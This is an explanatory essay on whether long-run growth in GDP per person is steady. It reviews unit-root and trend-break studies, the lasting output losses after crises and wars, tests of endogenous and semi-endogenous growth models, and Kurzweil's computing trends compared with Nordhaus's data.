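One break cannot capture both a wartime collapse and a slowdown a generation later. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed two and rejected the unit root for GDP per person in 12 of the same 16 countries. The search now covers every pair of years, so the threshold rises again, to 6.75 standard errors. The American figure of 8.88 clears it easily. Growth per person in the three periods looked like this in ten of the countries:

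| | Break years | Before the first break | Between the breaks | After the second, to 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| Canada | 1908, 1928 | 1.98 | 1.76 | 2.35 |
| Australia | 1891, 1927 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 1.87 |
| Britain | 1918, 1945 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| Norway | 1917, 1939 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3.21 |
| Sweden | 1916, 1963 | 1.27 | 2.93 | 2.11 |
| Denmark | 1939, 1975 | 1.53 | 2.70 | 1.53 |
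| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29 | 3.49 | 1.86 |
| Germany | 1944, 1958 | 1.83 | 6.81 | 2.76 |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69 | 7.68 | 3.29 |
| Average of all 16 | | 1.32 | 3.39 | 2.39 |

The German breaks are not statistically significant. Growth was on average nearly twice as fast in the last period as in the first, even though nine of the countries had slowed down after their postwar breaks. Only three of the 16 countries, the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands, ended within 5 percent of their original growth rates, which is evidence against steady growth being a general law of industrial economies.

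The slowdowns are also harder to date than is usually assumed. Only four of the nine fall between 1973 and 1975, in Japan, France, Denmark and the Netherlands. The second American break moves from 1955 to 1940 if the test holds the slope of the trend fixed. *Slowdowns and Meltdowns* (Ben-David and Papell, 1997), an earlier study of postwar data for 74 countries, found that growth slowed in the early 1970s in most industrial countries, but not in the United States, Canada or Britain. These methods can evidently miss a moderate slowdown or put it in the wrong decade, so they are weak evidence on whether American growth changed after 1973.

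The doubling has two main interpretations. The first is that growth tends to accelerate, as Paul Romer argued in 1986. Ben-David and Papell combined this with Mancur Olson's argument about vested interests, and found that the countries whose output fell furthest later accelerated the most. The second is catch-up with the United States. Excluding the years a country took to return to its own earlier trend still leaves in the years it then spent closing the gap with the United States, which took decades for Japan and Italy. Ben-David and colleagues accept that one cannot distinguish a permanently higher growth rate from a very long transition using a GDP series alone. Catch-up seems more likely to explain most of the increase in continental Europe and Japan, because their growth in the last period had already fallen well below its peak.

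### Later tests with different answers

Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, criticized the earlier tests. Those tests allowed for breaks if output returned to a trend, but not if it had a unit root, so they could wrongly classify a series with both a unit root and a break as returning to a broken trend. Earlier researchers had also imposed one or two breaks without first checking that there were any.

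Kejriwal and Lopez first tested for changes in slope, using tests that work whether or not there is a unit root. If the slope was stable, they looked for shifts in level. They then tested for a unit root, allowing for the same breaks both with and without one. In data for 19 countries from 1870 to 2006, they could not reject a unit root for any country, even at the 10 percent significance level.

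They also simulated economies with a unit root, a constant growth rate and a single shift in level four times the size of a typical yearly shock. A joint test for changes in level and slope detected instability in about 60 percent of cases. A test for a change in slope alone did so in 11 percent, compared with the intended 5 percent. Some of the growth breaks in earlier studies may therefore have been shifts in level.

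But their results show that growth sped up in most countries. Thirteen of the 19 had at least one clear change in growth rate, and nearly all of those grew much faster in the last period than in the first. British growth went from 1.1 to 1.8 percent a year after 1919, and Swedish growth from 1.3 to 2.5 percent after 1917. Australia and Canada had no break. The United States had one shift in level, in 1945, and a constant growth rate of 2.06 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 3.05.

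Chen and Zivot, in *Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, reanalyzed the 16-country data with a Bayesian model and estimated between one and five breaks, depending on the country. They assumed that output returns to trend between breaks, so their results do not bear on whether output has a unit root. Their main innovation was to let the size of the yearly shocks change as well, which matters because a run of very turbulent years can look like a change of trend.

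Chen and Zivot found breaks in United States growth in 1930 and 1947. Output per person grew by an average of 1.69 percent a year before the first break, 6.38 percent between the two and 1.90 percent afterwards. Typical shocks were 4.4 percent, 9.0 percent and 2.7 percent in the three periods. On this reading, the years of depression and war were a volatile interruption between two periods of similar growth. In other countries, Chen and Zivot confirmed that growth was faster after the war than before the first break. They found a postwar slowdown only in Italy, Switzerland and Japan.

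Their model has its own weakness, since it allows breaks as little as a year or two apart. The estimated growth rate for Germany between 1945 and 1948 is 171 percent a year, which is plainly not a trend. Chen and Zivot regard breaks in adjacent years as probable outliers.

The studies therefore agree more about growth than about the unit root. All of them find that American growth was roughly the same before the Depression and after the Second World War, and that most of the other countries grew faster after the war. Whether a study finds that output returns to its trend line depends heavily on the test it uses. Kejriwal and Lopez make a strong criticism of the earlier tests, but their own failure to find a return is weak evidence that there is none.

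### What happened after crises and disasters

A test on a single country's GDP must infer the effect of rare shocks from one or two examples. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena instead measured what followed many crises in *Growth Dynamics: The Myth of Economic Recovery* (2008), using data for 190 countries from 1960 to 2001. Output ended up about 4 percent below its previous path after a currency crisis, 7.5 percent below after a banking crisis and 10 percent below when both happened together. Ten years later, countries had regained less than one percentage point of the loss. Civil wars were the exception, as output partly rebounded after them.

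Banking crises often follow booms, so if output was unsustainably high beforehand, some of the apparent loss is the end of the boom. Cerra and Saxena also estimated their model on growth rates over the preceding few years, which makes a slow recovery hard to detect. An economy that closed half its gap in 13 years, as in the Solow example, would grow only slightly faster than normal in any one year. Neither problem seems large enough to hide a full recovery, since the estimated loss hardly shrinks in ten years.

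Robert Barro and José Ursúa studied larger shocks in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008). They counted 152 occasions in 36 countries on which GDP per person fell by at least 10 percent from peak to trough. The average fall was about 21 percent and lasted three and a half years. In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2013), Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa estimated how much consumption recovered after such crises, using data from 24 countries over more than a century. In a typical disaster, consumption fell by nearly 30 percent over several years. A little over half of the fall was later reversed, and the rest, roughly 14 percent of consumption, was permanent.

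Countries may regain a smaller share of lost output than of lost consumption, because governments at war hold consumption down to pay for the fighting, and it can recover quickly when the fighting stops. However, *The Price of War* found that output recovered fully from an average war in about 12 years. Nakamura and her co-authors analyzed wars and depressions together, which may explain part of the difference.

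On this evidence, whether a shock permanently lowers output depends on the kind of shock. Countries often regain much of the output they lose in wars but very little of what they lose in financial crises. At 2 percent growth, a permanent 14 percent loss of output sets a country back about seven and a half years.

### Why a century of data settles so little

Suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each year is independent of the others. The average over 50 years then has a standard error of 5/√50, or 0.7 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1 point. If average growth doubled from 1 to 2 percent between the first half-century and the second, the change would be one standard error, and a researcher using the conventional threshold of two would usually miss it.

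Chen and Zivot's figures allow a rough version of this calculation for the United States. With shocks of 4.4 percent in the 60 years to 1929 and 2.7 percent in the 43 years from 1947, the standard error of the change in growth is about 0.7 points. The estimated increase is 0.2 points, so the data fit any change between a fall of 1.2 points and a rise of 1.6. Britain had smaller shocks, and its growth rose by 1.1 points after the wars, which is about 2.7 standard errors by the same arithmetic. That is fairly good evidence of a real acceleration, though a researcher who chose the dates by looking at the data should set a threshold higher than 2 standard errors.

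All this assumes that shocks are permanent. If output instead returns quickly to a trend line, good and bad years cancel out, and the standard error of the change between two 50-year averages falls from 1 point to about 0.4. So testing whether growth has changed requires knowing whether output has a unit root. But Perron showed that the unit-root test is unreliable if growth has changed and the test does not allow for it. Kejriwal and Lopez call this a circular testing problem. They use tests that are valid with or without a unit root, but these produce wide intervals, such as the one for American growth.

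The unit-root tests have little statistical power. With 100 years of data and ρ at 0.95, the standard test detects the return to trend only about one time in ten. Rudebusch (1992), a re-examination also called *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, concluded that for many series the rival models imply very different persistence, but unit-root tests cannot tell them apart. In the example above, the slow-return economy is 19 percent richer after 30 years than the one with a unit root, which is a large difference for the people living there but very hard to detect in a century of noisy data.

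The definitions also overlap because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, a series with a break in every year is a series with a unit root. Perron's two permanent shocks and Nelson and Plosser's many therefore differ in degree, and each break a researcher adds to the first description moves it closer to the second.

The straightness of the American chart does not settle the matter either. A line drawn from the first observation to the last fits at both ends by construction. If every yearly shock were 5 percent and permanent, income in the middle of the period would typically differ from that line by a quarter to a third. American income was at least a third below such a line in 1933. Its return to the line by the end of World War II is the best evidence that the Depression left no permanent mark on output in the United States, but this is a single recovery, and military production contributed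 to it.

### Why the United States is an unusual example

The United States has the most famous growth chart of the 16 countries, but it is among the least typical. Ben-David and colleagues put American growth after 1955 at 105 percent of its rate before 1929, while the average country ended at 193 percent of its earlier rate. They warn against building theories of growth on the American case. In 1995, Charles Jones extrapolated the American trend from before 1929 and came close to later American income. The same method would have given figures far too low for France, Norway or Japan.

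The United States avoided the two things that most disturbed growth elsewhere. No army invaded it in either world war, and from about 1900 it had little catching up to do. Canada shared both advantages and had similarly steady growth. A theory that American institutions or science keep growth steady would have to explain why Canada's growth was also steady and why Britain's was not, even though Britain wasn't invaded either and was richer than the United States in 1870.

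Using the United States as the example is defensible because the question of why growth is steady applies mainly to frontier economies. The 13 other countries are then evidence against a law of steady growth for all industrial economies, but not against one limited to frontier economies.

This defence is reasonable, but it is weaker for the early part of the record. People study the United States because it is the leader now, and a country that ended up as the leader is unlikely to have had long periods of slow growth. An economist choosing the frontier economy in 1870 would have picked Britain, or perhaps Australia, which was richer still. From then until the First World War, British income per person grew only 1.1 percent a year, and Australian growth averaged 0.65 percent between 1891 and 1927. The United States was still catching up until about 1900, so part of its early growth was not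 frontier growth.

Paul Romer tracked whichever country had the highest productivity at the time and found that the leader's growth rate had risen since 1700. He also found that American growth, averaged over 40-year periods, increased between 1840 and 1978. Moses Abramovitz smoothed the figures differently and found a slowdown between 1870 and 1953. For the frontier as a whole, a growth rate that rose to about 2 percent around 1900 fits the record at least as well as one that has been constant since 1870.

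## 1986 to 2007: why large policy changes did not change the growth rate

Unlike wars and depressions, a higher tax rate or a larger research budget can last for generations. In the Solow model, even a lasting change like this affects only the level of income and not its long-run growth rate, because nothing in the model affects how fast technology grows. From 1986, economists built models that explain the growth of technology, and in most of them a lasting policy change permanently alters the growth rate. The American record fit these models poorly, since taxes, schooling and research all rose greatly during the twentieth century while growth stayed near 2 percent.

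### Models in which policy changes growth

Economists call these models endogenous, because growth comes from decisions inside the model. The simplest is the AK model:

Y = AK

Here A is a constant, the output that each unit of capital yields. K is capital in a broad sense that includes skills and knowledge as well as machines. Doubling K doubles output, so there are no diminishing returns, and the ratio of output to capital stays at A however much capital people accumulate. Capital therefore grows at the rate

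growth of K = s × A − δ

where s is again the saving rate and δ the share of capital that wears out each year.

Output per worker grows at the saving rate divided by the capital-output ratio, minus wear and tear and the growth of the workforce. With the numbers from the earlier worked case, that is 24/3 − 5 − 1 = 2 percent a year. If households begin to save 30 percent instead of 24, growth in the Solow economy rises only for a time, while the AK economy grows at 30/3 − 5 − 1 = 4 percent from then on. A tax that cut saving to 21 percent would halve the AK economy's growth to 1 percent.

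The early models avoid diminishing returns in different ways. In Paul Romer's 1986 model, firms learn as they invest and other firms copy what they learn, so each firm's investment makes everyone's capital more productive. In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, people who spend a given share of their time learning raise their skills by the same percentage each year, however skilled they already are. Sergio Rebelo showed in 1991 that growth can continue without spillovers between firms, as long as people can produce a core set of capital goods from those goods alone, with constant returns.

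Between 1990 and 1992, Paul Romer, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published newer models in which research drives growth. In Aghion and Howitt's version, a firm that invents a better product takes the market from the old producer, a process Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction. Each innovation raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Twice as many researchers innovate twice as often, so productivity grows twice as fast. A subsidy that permanently draws more people into research therefore raises the growth rate permanently.

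### Jones's test of 1995

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) turned these predictions into a test. If a variable permanently affects growth, but growth has shown no large lasting change, then either the variable has not changed much or something else has offset its effect.

He first imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. The forecast for 1987 is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. It averaged 1.91 percent from 1950 to 1987, a period that leaves out the Depression and the war.

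Newer data make the forecast look worse. In the figures Jones used in 2016, which run to 2007, growth was about half a percentage point faster after 1929 than before. The two extra decades cannot explain this, because growth between 1987 and 2007 was not unusually fast. Revisions to the official accounts probably explain most of it. Even a rise of half a point is small compared with the changes in investment and research.

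According to Jones, spending on machinery and vehicles in France, Germany, Britain and the United States rose from a little over 4 percent of GDP in the early 1950s to more than 7 percent in the late 1980s. In Japan it rose from 3.4 to 9.8 percent. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million in the late 1980s, and Japan's more than tripled between 1965 and 1987. Over the same decades, growth in total factor productivity had no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. Jones looked for something that could have offset the rise in investment, but the obvious candidates, schooling and openness to trade, were also rising and should have raised growth further.

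He also estimated how long a lasting rise in investment keeps growth higher. In 15 rich countries, investing one more percentage point of GDP raised output per person by about 1.1 percent in total, nearly all of it within six years. In the AK economy above, the gain would pass 1.1 percent in the fourth year and keep growing. The Solow model predicts a final gain of 1.3 to 2 percent, depending on capital's share, which is much closer to the estimate. Booms raise investment and output together, so part of the estimated effect could come from booms rather than investment. Jones repeated the calculation with a range of assumptions about investment's immediate effect, and in every version the boost to growth ended within eight years.

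### How much the test can rule out

The comparison of growth rates is imprecise. Jones estimates that American growth was 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–87 than in 1880–1929, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88 points. This range is wide enough that growth could have doubled or almost stopped between the two periods without the data clearly showing it.

The research models fail even so. If growth is proportional to the number of researchers, a fivefold increase should have raised American growth from about 2 percent to about 10 percent, far outside the interval. The AK model predicts a much smaller change, because total American investment rose only from 16.5 to 18.1 percent of GDP between the early 1950s and the late 1980s. With capital worth three years' output, that should have added about 0.5 percentage points to growth, too little for any test on a century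 of American data to detect. Countries where investment rose further provide better evidence against the AK model. Japanese investment rose from 16 to almost 30 percent of GDP, which should have added about 4.5 percentage points to growth, but Japanese growth fell over the period.

The results for other countries are mixed. Growth was higher in 1950–87 than in 1900–29 in all 14 that Jones examined, by 0.6 percentage points in Canada and 4.0 in Japan, but the increase was statistically significant in only six. Growth declined after 1950 in several of these countries. Jones attributes this pattern to recovery from the war. That explanation fits all six except Australia, though catch-up with American technology probably contributed more. The test is therefore most useful as evidence about the United States over a century and about the other countries after 1950.

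In *A Defense of AK Growth Models* (1998), Ellen McGrattan of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis objects that Jones's test of investment covers less than 40 years, while the AK model describes long-run trends. In data that go back to the nineteenth century, periods of high investment roughly coincide with periods of fast growth, and countries that invest more tend to grow faster. She also shows that investment in an AK economy can rise for a time without faster growth if the policy that raises it also changes how much people work or how much capital firms need for each unit of output.

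Her point about the short period is reasonable, but the correlations between investment and growth do not favour the AK model over its rivals. A country catching up with the frontier grows fast and invests heavily, because new factories are profitable there. The Solow model predicts the same correlation during the transition, which can last for decades.

### Taxes and national policies

The rise of the income tax is a second test. Stokey and Rebelo (1995), in *Growth Effects of Flat-Rate Taxes*, point to the early 1940s, when American income tax revenue jumped from about 2 to 15 percent of output and stayed high. GDP per person grew about as fast afterwards as it had before.

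Economists' estimates of how much such a change would affect growth ranged from zero, in a 1990 paper by Lucas, to eight percentage points, in a 1993 paper by Larry Jones, Rodolfo Manuelli and Peter Rossi, according to an earlier version of *Growth Effects of Flat-Rate Taxes*. In Lucas's model, growth comes from learning, and the main cost of learning is the wage a student gives up. An income tax reduces both that wage and the higher wage the student later earns by the same proportion, so it hardly affects the decision to study. The effect is much larger if learning also requires goods that students buy out of taxed income, or if people readily work and save less when taxes rise. Stokey and Rebelo conclude that Lucas's finding of little or no effect is robust and fits the American evidence.

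The evidence rules out an effect of eight points, but not a moderate one. *Growth Effects of a Flat Tax* uses an endogenous growth model fitted to the American economy. It predicts that replacing the federal income tax with a flat tax that raises the same revenue would permanently increase growth by 0.18 to 0.85 points. Even the upper figure is well inside Jones's confidence interval, and an increase of 0.18 points would be very hard to detect in the annual data.

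The effect of taxes on growth also depends on government spending. Gale and Samwick (2014), in *Effects of Income Tax Changes on Economic Growth*, argue that tax cuts do little for long-run growth unless the government also cuts spending, because deficits absorb savings that would otherwise finance investment. In the United States, the new revenue paid for a war in the 1940s and later for the armed forces, roads, research and universities. The American experience is therefore better evidence of the effect of a larger government as a whole than of the effect of taxes alone.

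William Easterly, who spent many years at the World Bank, studied the same question across countries. In 1993 he and Rebelo wrote of income taxes, "If these do not affect the rate of growth, what does?" (quoted by the Show-Me Institute, a free-market think tank in Missouri). Yet they found it hard to isolate any effect of taxation in the data. In another 1993 paper, *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, Easterly, Michael Kremer, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers compared countries' growth from one decade to the next. The correlation between decades was only 0.1 to 0.3 for growth, but 0.6 to 0.9 for policies and other national characteristics. Because these policies and characteristics changed so little, they cannot explain most of the large changes in growth.

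In *National Policies and Economic Growth* (2005), Easterly re-examined the many studies linking growth to inflation, trade barriers, budget deficits and similar policies. The link largely disappeared without the countries that had extreme policies, such as very high inflation or a badly overvalued currency. This fits the American record. Extreme policies can do great harm, but rich countries seldom adopt them, and differences within the normal range seem to affect growth too little to measure.

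### Why more researchers need not mean faster growth

Research was the largest failure of the endogenous models, and Jones traced it to one assumption. Let R be the number of researchers and A the level of technology, as in the Solow model. The number of new ideas each year is

new ideas = θ × R × Aᵠ

where θ is a constant and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers, as the microscope helped biologists. If it is negative, the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

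growth of A = θ × R / A¹⁻ᵠ

In the first research models, φ is exactly 1. A then drops out of the right-hand side, and growth depends only on the number of researchers. If the population kept growing, growth would speed up without limit.

If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth can stay constant only if R rises as fast as A¹⁻ᵠ, which means that

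growth of A = growth of R / (1 − φ)

Research can grow faster than the population only while the share of people who do research is rising, and that share cannot rise forever. In the long run, technology therefore grows at n/(1 − φ), where n is the population growth rate. This is called semi-endogenous growth because technology still comes from people who do research for profit, but subsidies and taxes do not appear in the formula for technology's long-run growth rate.

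A single doubling of research shows why. On a path of constant growth, technology (A) is proportional to the number of researchers (R) raised to the power γ, where γ is 1/(1 − φ), or smaller if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If γ is one third, doubling the number of researchers eventually multiplies technology by 2 to the power of one third, or about 1.26. Suppose the number of researchers was growing by 6 percent a year, which kept technology growing by 2 percent a year. The government then doubles the number of researchers overnight, after which it again grows by 6 percent a year.

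| Years after the doubling | Yearly growth of technology | Technology, with no doubling = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 percent | 100 |
| 10 | 2.8 percent | 113 |
| 20 | 2.4 percent | 119 |
| 50 | 2.1 percent | 125 |
| 100 | 2.0 percent | 126 |

Growth doubles at first, as it does when φ is 1. But the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls back to its old rate, leaving technology 26 percent above its old path. If φ were 1, doubling the number of researchers and then holding it constant would keep growth at 4 percent, and after a century technology would be about seven times as high as on its old path.

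The two cases differ less if φ is only slightly below 1. Doubling research would then raise growth for so long, and technology by so much, that a government planning for the next century could treat the faster growth as permanent. The case for ignoring policy depends on φ being well below 1, and direct measurements of research productivity are better evidence about φ than the American growth chart is.

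### Jones's alternative: growth from temporary boosts

Semi-endogenous growth theory explains why more research did not permanently raise the growth rate. But a rise in research or schooling should still cause a temporary boom, and the American chart shows no long boom followed by a decline. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, proposed that the entire recent record was such a boom. If research and schooling rise a little every year, each rise temporarily lifts growth a little, and together the rises can hold growth steady at a rate well above the one the economy could sustain without them. Similarly, in the Solow model, if households saved a slightly larger share of their income every year, growth would stay above its long-run rate for as long as the share kept rising.

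Both research and schooling did rise for decades. The average American aged 25 or over had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993. The share of American workers doing research roughly tripled, from about a quarter of a percent to more than three-quarters. Because ideas cross borders, Jones counts researchers in France, West Germany, Japan and Britain as well, and he assumes that only these countries and the United States advance the frontier. The number of researchers in the five countries grew by 4.8 percent a year, four times as fast as their total workforce. He divides the growth of American output per hour between 1950 and 1993 as follows:

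| Source | Points of yearly growth | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| More capital relative to output | 0.09 | 4 percent |
| Workers moving out of production | −0.01 | −1 percent |
| More schooling | 0.63 | 32 percent |
| Larger share of workers doing research | 0.97 | 49 percent |
| Growth of the five countries' workforce | 0.32 | 16 percent |
| Total | 2.00 | 100 percent |

Only the workforce's contribution could continue indefinitely, and only if the workforce kept growing. Schooling and research intensity produced about 80 percent of growth, but neither can rise forever, because people can't spend their whole lives in school and the share of workers doing research can't exceed 100 percent. If both stopped rising, growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 percent a year. The decline might take a long time. In Jones's middle case, the growth rate of technology takes about 26 years to halve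 after research intensity levels off, though other plausible parameter values give between 3 and 82 years.

The schooling figure is fairly solid, because it rests on many studies of how much more people earn for each extra year in school. The research figure is much less certain. Jones set γ at 0.268 to make the items add up to 2.00, so their total is not evidence for the theory. His separate estimates of γ range from 0.05 to 0.33. At 0.20, the table would leave 17 percent of growth unexplained, and at 0.05 it would leave more than half unexplained.

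The count of researchers has flaws too. Its official definition covers mainly graduates in science and engineering, and Jones notes that it would probably have excluded the young Bill Gates and Steve Jobs. Companies have also moved much of their tinkering into formal laboratories, so the count may exaggerate the increase in research. If research intensity grew half as fast as the figures show, the sustainable share of growth would rise to only 25 percent.

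### Whether steady growth was a coincidence

If growth came mostly from temporary sources, something must explain why they added up to about 2 percent for so long. Jones says it would take "an amazing coincidence" for wildly different movements to cancel out. He prefers the simpler possibility that each source grew at a roughly constant rate.

This is largely true of schooling, since attainment rose at a fairly even pace for most of the twentieth century. Research grew less evenly. American research intensity rose substantially between about 1955 and 1975, when the government was funding the space programme and an arms build-up, and total research worldwide grew more slowly later on.

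The nineteenth century is harder to explain with Jones's theory. School enrolment began to rise sharply only around 1900, and organised industrial research was rare before then. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1977 that a rising investment rate and a rising capital-output ratio drove much of American growth in the nineteenth century. When these stopped rising, growth did not fall, because schooling and research replaced them as sources of growth. Jones's theory does not explain why the new sources arrived at about the right time and contributed about as much growth as the old ones.

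Growth was not perfectly steady, however, so its temporary sources had to replace one another only roughly. Even losing schooling's 0.63 points for the whole of 1950–93 would have left income about 24 percent lower by the end, which would look like a slight bend on a long logarithmic chart. The statistical tests would probably have missed it too, since the change in growth is much smaller than the margin of error in Jones's comparison of growth rates.

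Steady growth would be even less of a coincidence if schooling and research rose for the same reason. Jones suggests that research grew because the world economy was becoming more open and more developed, which increased both the market for new ideas and the number of people able to produce them. Richer families can also afford to keep their children in school longer. In both cases, growth helps to produce more growth. This would explain why schooling and research kept rising together, but not why growth was 2 percent instead of 1 or 3.

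### Offsetting taxes and public capital

Narayana Kocherlakota and Kei-Mu Yi defended endogenous growth by arguing that governments raised growth with one policy while lowering it with another. Their first test uses temporary policy changes. In the AK model, one year of extra investment leaves capital and output permanently higher. In the Solow model, the extra capital wears out and output returns to its old path. In *A Simple Time Series Test of Endogenous vs. Exogenous Growth Models* (1996), they looked for permanent effects of seven American policy variables and found them for only two, the government's stocks of non-military equipment and non-military structures, such as roads and buildings. They report that the equipment result was not robust. The one remaining result is weak evidence, since seven independent tests with a 5 percent error rate would produce at least one false positive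 30 percent of the time.

Kocherlakota and Yi's second study, *Is there endogenous long-run growth?* (1996), tests for the offsetting directly. It uses up to 100 years of American data and 160 years of British data to estimate how growth responds to present and past policy. If a policy change affects only the level of output, growth rises for a few years and later falls below normal by the same total amount, so the estimated effects sum to zero. When the regression includes both a tax variable and a public capital variable, the sum usually differs significantly from zero. When it leaves one of them out, policy appears to have no lasting effect on growth.

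Taxes and public capital tend to rise together because taxes pay for the capital. Suppose higher taxes reduce growth by half a percentage point and the roads and sewers they finance add half a point. Growth stays the same, and a researcher who looks only at taxes will conclude that they do not matter. Such an offset is more plausible than one between unrelated trends. Robert Barro's 1990 model of public spending also helps explain why growth might not change. Growth in the model first rises and then falls as the government expands, so near the peak a moderate change in the government's size has almost no effect on growth.

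But the offset would have to stay nearly exact for a very long time, through the tax increase of the 1940s and all that followed, and much of the new revenue went to pensions and defence rather than roads. The argument also doesn't explain why the research models fail. Only an enormous tax increase, or some other powerful drag on growth, could hide the effect those models predict from a fivefold rise in research.

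### Research spread over more products

Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt, one of the authors of the 1992 creative destruction model, offered a defence that deals with research. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, keep φ at 1 but assume that a larger population creates more kinds of product. Each product needs its own improvements, so growth depends on research per product:

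growth of A = θ × R / Q

where Q is the number of products. If Q grows in line with the population, R/Q depends on the share of people or income that a country devotes to research. A fivefold rise in the number of researchers has no effect on growth if the number of products also rises fivefold, but a lasting rise in research's share does. Policy therefore keeps its growth effect. Ha and Howitt call this version Schumpeterian growth theory.

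They argue that growth stayed steady because American spending on research and development (R&D) did too, at between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000. They also found evidence against Jones's semi-endogenous model, in which productivity growth depends on how fast research grows. The growth rate of the number of researchers fell more than threefold after 1953, so under the model TFP growth should eventually have fallen as well, but it had no significant trend between 1950 and 2000.

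Ha and Howitt then fitted both theories to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used them to predict productivity up to 2000 from the research that countries actually did. The semi-endogenous theory's errors were almost twice as large on average as the other theory's, because it kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was picking up. This is a real failure, but the sample period favours Ha and Howitt's conclusion because it ends during a productivity revival that faded within a few years. Over the full period, neither theory fitted the data much better than a straight line.

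The choice of research measure matters just as much. R&D was only about 1.4 percent of GDP in 1953, so the stable period begins just after a rapid rise. If spending on space and defence is left out, research rose steadily as a share of GDP, and the growth in the number of researchers shows no significant decline. Ha and Howitt oppose leaving it out because military research helped to create the computer and aircraft industries. They acknowledge that these trends fit Jones's theory better than their own, although their theory still produces better forecasts. The share of workers doing research rose on every measure. The increase was far larger over the whole century, because formal research was a tiny part of the American economy in 1900, when growth was already close to its later rate. That is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the research share sets the growth rate, unless most invention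 at the time was informal.

Jones mainly objects that the theory needs two conditions to hold exactly, which he calls a double knife-edge. φ must equal 1, and the number of products must grow in proportion to the population. If φ is a little lower, growth fades, and if products multiply a little more slowly than people, growth accelerates. Ha and Howitt reply that their estimates do not support the values a semi-endogenous model requires either, but many of those estimates are imprecise. The semi-endogenous model also produces steady growth forever only if the population grows at a constant rate forever, which is a strong assumption.

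The theories give similar accounts of most of the past but different predictions for a country that keeps its research share constant while its population stops growing. In Ha and Howitt's model, the country's productivity would keep growing at the same rate, while in Jones's model its growth would slowly fall to zero.

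## Technology trends through wars and depressions, and why they look smooth

Growth theories represent technology as a single quantity, A, that nobody can observe directly. But there are records of how particular technologies improved, such as the cost of a calculation or the hours of work needed to build an aircraft. Some of these records cover the Depression and both world wars, so they offer a more direct test of whether such shocks delay invention.

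### Kurzweil's claim about computing

The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that wars and depressions do not disrupt technology trends. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that the amount of computation a dollar buys had risen a trillion-fold in a century, with no visible effect from the Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. He had drawn this trend in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) from 49 well-known machines, going back to the tabulators of the 1890 census. His figures show a smooth acceleration rather than a constant growth rate, with computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001.

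The economist William Nordhaus found something much less smooth. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on 253 devices and estimated what each one charged, in effect, for a standard set of calculations. The cost fell at these rates, after inflation:

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 percent |
| 1945–55 | 45 percent |
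| 1955–65 | 43 percent |
| 1965–75 | 36 percent |
| 1975–85 | 22 percent |
| 1985–95 | 74 percent |
| 1995–2006 | 61 percent |

These are logarithmic rates, so a cost that halves every year counts as falling by 69 percent a year. A simpler comparison of typical machines puts progress before the war at about 3 percent a year, which Nordhaus considers close to the average for the whole economy. Kurzweil's doubling every three years would be 23 percent a year. His rate is probably higher because his first period, 1910 to 1950, includes the first electronic computers. A single rate for the whole period spreads their sudden advantage over the decades before they existed.

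The best-fitting date for the break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The war probably sped up computing, since governments built several of the first electronic machines for war work such as codebreaking and calculating artillery tables. The timing alone is weak evidence, however. Nintil accepts computing as a possible wartime break but points out that anyone who examines enough trends will find one that improved in the period of interest.

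The Depression's effect is harder to judge. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the price and performance data reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates of the performance of early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. If progress at Kurzweil's early rate had stopped for five years, computing would have ended up 3.2 times as expensive as it would have been otherwise. That difference is about the size of the measurement error, and it would take up 4 percent of the height of a chart that covers a trillion-fold improvement. Kurzweil's chart therefore can't show that the Depression had no effect.

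Progress in computing has also varied since the war. Nordhaus could not explain why it slowed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) reports that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### Kurzweil's growth forecasts

Kurzweil's theory resembles the first research models of growth. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, which accompanies his 2005 book, computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge, and the amount of knowledge added each year is proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate, as in the research models when φ is 1 and the number of researchers is constant. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil adds that spending on computing grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. Jones's evidence that growth stayed the same while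 research multiplied counts against this version, at least for the economy as a whole.

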